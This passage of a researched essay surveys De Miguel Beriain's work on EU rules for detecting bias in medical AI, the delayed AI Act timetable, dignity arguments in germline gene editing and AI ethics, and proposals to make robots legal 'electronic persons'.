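| Purpose | Detecting and correcting bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | Research, public health and other approved purposes, including training and testing algorithms |
| Where the work happens | On the systems of the developer or user, with no access for other parties | In a secure environment, from which users can take only anonymous results |
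| The patient's say | No consent required | Can opt out, with some exceptions |
| Afterwards | The developer or user deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends | The original records stay with the hospital or other holder |

Article 4a also requires strong security, strict control over who sees the data, and a written explanation of why nothing else would do.

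Lazcoz and de Miguel conclude that the two approaches may have very different effects on privacy and on protection against discrimination. Article 4a tightly limits the purpose for which sensitive data can be used, but many companies may end up holding such data, each with its own security. It also does little for groups that are barely represented in a company's data. The EHDS could include those groups because it draws on records from entire health services, but it makes far more people's records available for far more purposes, though under closer control. The opt-out reduces the loss of privacy but could create bias if people from some groups opt out more often.

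De Miguel is sceptical of the whole strategy. He told the University of the Basque Country that "simply throwing more data at the problem" is reductionist, because it treats bias as a matter of code and data alone. The obvious reply is that nobody can find bias without sensitive data. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare black and white patients only because the hospital had recorded race, and a developer who had deleted that column to protect privacy would not have seen the bias.

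The reply is right that developers need sensitive data to find bias, and De Miguel doesn't really deny it. He accepts that more data may sometimes be necessary and asks where and how people will process them. Whether developers need more sensitive data to correct bias depends on its cause. Data on more patients would not have helped the cost program, because the fault was in what it predicted, but the mole tool probably does need more photographs of dark skin.

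The University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* notes that some European countries don't collect data on ethnicity for historical reasons. Legal permission to use such data doesn't help where none exist. Niemiec and colleagues see another problem in the strict necessity requirement. Developers may need ethnicity data to find out whether a tool works differently for different groups, but they may struggle to justify using the data before they have any sign that it does. They could instead seek explicit consent under the GDPR, but the people who agree may not be representative.

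Niemiec and colleagues point out that because developers must delete the data behind a correction, a notified body may be unable to check them. Even so, they are more hopeful than Lazcoz and De Miguel, and expect the Act's requirements to help reduce bias in medical AI. De Miguel thinks the two laws set careful rules on where and how data may be used, but less ambitious ones on who may verify the results and at what stage.

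### Testing in hospitals and after sale

Lazcoz and de Miguel find the emphasis on the period before sale rather weak and want more ambitious control of bias once a system is in use. They suggest that validation could be mandatory after marketing as well as during design and development. De Miguel compares this to testing a new drug on a small scale. A system would start in a single hospital, for example, and move to others once it had proved safe and effective.

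The comparison with drugs helps only up to a point, because software depends on local equipment, records and habits, while a drug acts on bodies that are broadly alike from one city to the next. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning system, made by the company Epic, at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in the study, and performed much worse than the developer had reported. A trial in one hospital can stop a bad system early, but a good result there doesn't guarantee that the system will work well in another hospital.

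One hospital also sees too few patients to determine whether a tool is biased. If it saw ten melanomas on dark skin in a year, a tool that detects only 70% of them would have a 15% chance of catching nine or ten. To confirm a detection rate of 90% to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 140 such melanomas, which would take fourteen years to see. Hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their totals of detected and missed cancers for each group, without sharing any patient's record.

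Continuous validation would still be expensive, because someone has to find out what happened to the patients the tool cleared, perhaps by having dermatologists re-examine a random sample. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. Delay can also harm patients. At the rates in the breast-screening example, a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would miss about 47 more cancers for each year it waited for such software. Slow, staged testing therefore makes most sense for systems that have not yet done well in a large trial. Systems that have could spread faster, with checks on the groups that the trial covered poorly.

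De Miguel wants ethics committees and evaluation agencies to be more active. He chairs an ethics committee for drug research and may be optimistic about what such bodies can do. They mainly review studies, and would need staff and data to monitor software in daily use. Agencies that advise health services on what to buy have more leverage, because they could recommend paying for a tool only if its maker reports results by group.

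He would also let outside parties, including civil society, validate systems in secure environments. The case for this is strong because outsiders raised the alarm about both the cost program and COMPAS. The EHDS could give them data, but they would also need access to the system. A developer could place a copy in the secure environment, where outsiders could run it but not remove it.

These proposals keep the AI Act's risk-based approach, unlike Ploug and Holm's case for regulating through rights, but they respond to a weakness in that approach. A system's risk level depends largely on its intended purpose, so a tool that turns out to fail one group stays in the same tier as one that works for everyone.

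### The law in December 2026

The AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including many tools for courts and police | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including most medical AI | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

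Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic tool that never has to meet the Act's requirements on bias.

The rule on using sensitive data to look for bias changed too, and the new version already applies. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, such as hospitals, and providers and users of other AI. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for this wider use to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, and legislators kept the strict standard. Hospitals can now use sensitive data to look for bias in their AI tools, though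 Article 4a does not require them to. This fits De Miguel's concern with what happens after sale. Developers of medical AI can also use the data this way now, but their duty to look for bias does not apply until August 2028.

The amendments meet De Miguel's other proposals only in part. Developers of medical AI may now use the Act's procedure for testing in real-world conditions before sale, which could include a trial in one hospital, but they are not required to. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, by August 2027. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to monitor them after sale, but the Commission will issue guidance with a voluntary template for their monitoring plans instead of the binding one the original Act called for. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation through the market surveillance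 authorities, but civil society groups have no such right.

The EHDS entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on research and other secondary uses will not apply to most data until March 2029, or to genetic data until March 2031. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process.

By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where existing product law, including device law, protects people well enough to justify limiting the matching duties in the AI Act. If Lazcoz and De Miguel are right about device law, the Act's duties on bias should stay in full.

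## Human dignity, gene editing and the legal status of machines

De Miguel began writing about AI while he was still arguing about germline editing, which many people wanted to ban in the name of human dignity. Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person's descendants can inherit the change. In November 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose CCR5 gene he had altered to make them more resistant to HIV. De Miguel condemned the experiment but not germline editing itself.

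### Six arguments for a ban

In *Un análisis ético de las nuevas tecnologías de edición genética*, De Miguel Beriain and Armaza Armaza (2018) reject six arguments for a ban or a moratorium.

| Argument for a ban | Their reply |
|---|---|
| Editing is too dangerous | Research can reduce the risk, and an embryo that nobody transfers to a womb has no descendants to endanger |
| Embryo screening already prevents the same diseases | Screening does not work for every couple and cannot replace editing in basic research |
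| Research destroys embryos | Scientists can use embryos left over from fertility treatment, or ones that could never develop |
| The human genome is sacred | Ordinary reproduction and chemotherapy also alter inherited DNA |
| Editing changes the child's identity | Nobody has defined genetic identity, and health matters more |
| Editing leads to eugenics | The law can allow some uses and forbid others |

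The reply on screening is correct but applies to few patients. If each parent carries one copy of a recessive disease gene, about three-quarters of their embryos will be healthy, and a clinic can select one of those. Editing is needed only when no healthy embryo is likely, for example because both parents have the disease.

De Miguel and Armaza imagine a malicious scientist who alters a fetus's genetic identity, and a second scientist who could restore it. A rule that protects genetic identity at all costs would forbid the second scientist from restoring the original.

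Their answer on eugenics takes the form of a dilemma. If the law cannot stop parents from moving on from preventing disease to choosing intelligence or looks, a ban is useless, because the technique already exists. If the law can stop them, there is no need to ban the acceptable uses. They cite cloning, where they claim that nearly all regulators allowed cloned embryos for therapy and prohibited cloned babies, and no cloned babies followed. (Germany and France in fact prohibited both.)

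The dilemma leaves out the most likely case, in which a ban prevents most misuse but not all of it. It is also hard to reconcile with their warning that a total ban would drive such a cheap technique into black markets, since anyone who can evade a total ban can evade a partial one. They could answer that a partial ban leaves the black market with fewer customers, because parents who want to prevent a disease could go to a licensed clinic.

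### Dignity and the alternative to a ban

In January 2019, the Spanish Bioethics Committee, which De Miguel later joined, declared that gene editing for enhancement violates human dignity and equality. It put He Jiankui's experiment in this category. The committee was less critical of strictly curative editing, saying only that it raises ethical problems.

De Miguel Beriain (2019), in *¿Modificar o no modificar el genoma de nuestra descendencia?*, replied that dignity gives no grounds for treating cures differently from enhancements. If dignity rests on the genome, a cure alters it as much as an enhancement does. If the wrong lies in parents choosing a child's characteristics, choosing health is wrong too. He argued that the committee cannot say that saving a life justifies the violation, because dignity is absolute and forbids enslaving people even to save their lives. He concluded that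 either every deliberate edit violates dignity or edits made for the sake of health never do.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had already suggested a way to separate them. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* explains his view that people's understanding of themselves as moral agents depends partly on nobody having designed their genes. He would still accept editing to prevent grave disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree to it, which they cannot do with editing for musical talent. De Miguel partly concedes the point, since he accepts that using a child to fulfil the parents' ambitions could offend dignity. But Habermas's test may not help the committee much, because few people would object to having been made resistant to HIV.

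De Miguel judges a gene edit by whether it makes anyone else worse off. He calls health an absolute good, because one child's strong immune system takes nothing from other children. Intelligence is largely a positional good, because if some children become cleverer, others fall behind in the competition for the best jobs. De Miguel acknowledges that Julian Savulescu, who looks only at the benefit to the edited child, would disagree. The two kinds of good overlap more than De Miguel suggests, since good health helps people compete for jobs and a cleverer generation might cure more diseases.

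De Miguel would support basic research instead of a ban, and allow clinical use once testing shows that the benefits justify the risks. An ethics committee would supervise each application. He wants the public and its elected representatives, not scientists or expert committees alone, to decide which uses to permit, because the technology could change society. He and Armaza also call for changes to Spanish law and possibly to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine.

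De Miguel Beriain (2019) adds in *Should we modify our embryos?* that failing to correct the gene for Tay-Sachs, a fatal childhood disease, is almost as wrong as introducing it. Yet he would delay most uses of embryo editing until access is less unequal. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a healthy child takes nothing from others. If that view is right, unequal access is a reason to help more families rather than make them all wait.

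De Miguel has also appealed to dignity in favour of gene editing. According to Boardman (2020), in *Letter to the editor. Gene editing and disabled people*, he argued that life without a disability is preferable, and that it would be unethical to force people to suffer in order to preserve disability in society. Many disabled people dispute the first claim, because much of their hardship comes from how others treat them. The second claim does not depend on the first being true of every disability. Here dignity means that nobody should have to suffer merely as a means to other people's ends.

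### Clinical trials on embryos

Germline therapy would have to be tested before EU countries could permit it, but Article 90 of the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation forbids gene therapy trials that modify "the subject's germline genetic identity". In *The EU legal framework on clinical trials directed to therapeutic germline gene alteration*, Faltus and de Miguel Beriain (2023) argue that this may not be a total ban, since legislators who wanted one could have left out the word "identity". Correcting a disease gene might not change who someone is. The drafting history does not settle the question, because the only justification for the current wording was that the new regulation should not fall behind the old directive.

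Faltus and De Miguel see the embryo's legal status as a larger obstacle. In two patent cases, *Brüstle* (2011) and *ISCO* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that any cell or group of cells with the inherent capacity to develop into a human being is an embryo, and that inventions that require destroying an embryo cannot be patented. Faltus and De Miguel conclude that the embryo is a legal subject throughout EU law, on the principle "same legislator, same entity, same status". An embryo in a trial would therefore be a participant with a right to physical integrity.

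This makes a control group almost impossible. A clinic would normally discard an embryo with a serious inherited disease. To create an untreated group, doctors would have to transfer such an embryo to a womb and let a child be born ill for comparison. The child could not switch to the treatment later. It is doubtful that anyone could consent on the embryo's behalf to something that helps only others.

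Researchers might get around this problem, because trials for rare diseases do not always need an untreated group. The trials of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, compared treated babies with records of earlier patients. The principle about status is also doubtful. Faltus and De Miguel accept that the two judgments bind only in patent law, and legislators often give the same thing a different status for different purposes, as when they allow a company to own property but not to vote.

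Their reading also has an odd result. Altering sperm before fertilisation would escape Article 90, because there is no genetic identity yet to modify, but making the same change to the embryo a few hours later might be illegal. They ask whether the existing restrictions rest on fundamental ethical reasons or merely on current legislation.

### Dignity in AI ethics

De Miguel applied one lesson from this debate to AI in print, in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín et al., 2025), which he co-wrote. The thirteen authors warn against using dignity loosely about AI, and recall that some of them had rejected it as a convincing reason to stop genetic technologies. For the genetic argument they cite papers by Vera Lúcia Raposo and by Seppe Segers and Heidi Mertes, not De Miguel's. His proposal to test medical AI in stages borrows from drug trials generally. The black-market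 argument could also be applied to AI models that anyone can download, but that parallel is not De Miguel's.

Rueda and colleagues distinguish two main ideas of dignity. Status dignity depends on a person's rank, manners or virtue, so people can have more or less of it and others can take it away. Intrinsic dignity is an inviolable worth that every person is said to have just by being human. The idea has roots in the Christian belief that God made humans in his image, and in Immanuel Kant's view that beings who can give themselves moral rules must never be treated merely as means. The AI Act mentions dignity six times without defining it.

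Rueda and colleagues argue that if intrinsic dignity is inviolable, AI cannot, strictly speaking, damage it. An autonomous weapon can kill a soldier without reducing the soldier's worth. AI could damage status dignity, for example by humiliating someone, but critics would then have to specify the harm.

A lawyer could fairly reply that "inviolable" means nobody *may* violate dignity, not that nobody can. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights calls human dignity inviolable and requires that it be respected and protected, which would be pointless if it were never at risk. Rueda and colleagues accept a similar reading, in which violating dignity means treating people as if they had none. The critic still has to explain which ways of treating people do this and why.

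They think people often skip that step. Dignity stirs strong feelings, which makes it a good campaign slogan, and it can end a discussion before anyone has given a reason. People also often say "dignity" when they mean something more specific, such as autonomy, equality or protection from harm. This helps explain how writers have used dignity both to defend and to oppose care robots for older people.

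Suppose a care home buys a robot that helps a man use the toilet. Supporters of the robot say it protects his dignity, because he no longer needs a stranger's help. Opponents say it damages his dignity, because a machine has replaced human contact. If the first group talked about privacy instead, and the second about loneliness, the home could ask him which matters more, and perhaps arrange for someone to visit at other times of day.

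Lexo Zardiashvili and Eduard Fosch-Villaronga see the breadth of dignity as an advantage and propose dignity as a basis for governing robots. A broad principle can cover harms that nobody thought to list. For example, a woman with dementia may believe that her companion robot loves her. She is happy, nobody has injured her, and her care home treats all residents alike, but many people would still feel that something is wrong. Dignity gives a regulator a reason to investigate before anyone has worked out exactly what is wrong. It is also well established in European law, as a new list of AI principles would not be.

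Dignity can also set a firm limit, whereas officials routinely weigh privacy or autonomy against other goods. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the military shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because the state would be using innocent passengers as mere objects to save others. Replacing dignity with more flexible values could remove that protection. De Miguel himself relied on it when he said that nobody may enslave a person to save a life.

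But the German court explained what the state would be doing to the passengers, which is the kind of detail Rueda and colleagues want. Dignity seems most useful as a reason to look for a wrong, and as a limit once someone has identified that wrong. It is much less useful for deciding whether a care home should buy a robot. De Miguel's other work on AI mostly follows this advice, since he defended Loomis by appealing to the right to contest evidence and patients by appealing to autonomy.

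### Could a machine have dignity?

De Miguel's interest in dignity beyond anthropocentrism goes back to his philosophy doctorate. According to the University of the Basque Country, one of his supervisors was Txetxu Ausín, later a co-author of the 2025 article. In *Dignidad ¿humana?*, De Miguel Beriain (2017) proposes a concept of dignity that does not depend on being human, arguing that nobody has found a reasonable basis for the special value people attribute to humans. The 2017 article also discusses "marginal cases", a standard problem for anyone who bases that value on a capacity such as reason, because newborn babies cannot reason and some animals may be able to.

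De Miguel has no known public position on legal personhood for robots or AI.

Rueda and colleagues discuss whether a machine could have dignity, a question about moral status, or whether something matters morally for its own sake. Carmen Krämer thinks the word "dignity" only adds confusion and that robot ethics should avoid it. John-Stewart Gordon argues that an AI system with the right properties could have dignity in Kant's sense, and Kestutis Mosakas adds that neither what it is made of nor how it came about would rule this out. If dignity depends on reason and moral autonomy, it is hard to see why only biological beings could have it. In practice, it is difficult to tell whether a system gives itself moral rules or only produces convincing text about them.

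The thirteen authors are agnostic about whether dignity helps this debate. They suggest that people who want to keep using the term may one day have to stop reserving it for humans, but they do not argue for legal personhood.

### Electronic persons

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights or duties, and it can exist without moral status. A company can own a building and owe damages, although nobody thinks it can suffer. Animals can suffer, and most legal systems protect them from cruelty without making them legal persons.

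In a non-binding resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament was thinking mainly about compensation, and this was one of several options, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

The argument for making robots legal persons starts from the difficulty of proving fault. If a robot keeps learning after sale and injures someone, the manufacturer can blame how the owner trained it, the owner can blame the software, and the victim may be unable to prove either wrong. If the robot were a legal person with its own money or insurance, the victim could claim against it directly. Legislators could model the robot's legal status on that of a foundation, a fund with a legal identity and people to manage it.

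Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that companies could use robots with legal personhood to avoid liability. They accept that legislators can make almost anything a legal person and choose its rights and duties. But they think giving robots this status would not serve the people the law already protects, because a robot may have nothing to pay with and punishment would not deter it as it deters a human.

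In a hypothetical case, a company runs a hundred delivery robots, each an electronic person with €50,000 in assets. One of them hits a cyclist, who needs €400,000 in compensation. If the cyclist can sue only the robot, she loses €350,000 while the company keeps its profits from the other ninety-nine. Legislators could require each robot to carry €1 million of insurance, and she would receive the full amount. But they could require the company to buy the same insurance, as they do for cars, without making the robots legal persons.

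Defenders of electronic persons can reply that limited companies also protect their owners from debts, and society accepts this because companies are useful. Courts can sometimes hold owners liable when they abuse this protection, and could do the same with robots. Legislators could therefore make electronic persons work, but victims might still gain nothing from them. The idea would be more useful for a system that held its own money and had no identifiable owner, though even then a court might simply seize the money.

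More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. *Personalidad jurídica e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) notes that the option is not currently under consideration in EU law. The AI Act places its duties on people and organisations, such as providers and deployers, rather than on AI systems.

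A new Product Liability Directive likewise treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must compensate people for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. If the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court must presume the product was defective once the victim has shown that a defect was likely. These rules address much of the original argument for creating electronic persons.

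The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not, for example, a wrongly rejected loan application. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made some other claims against AI users and developers easier to prove. Electronic personhood alone would not close this gap, because a rejected applicant would still have to show that the system had done something wrong. Legislators could remove that requirement, but they could just as easily remove it for claims against the bank.
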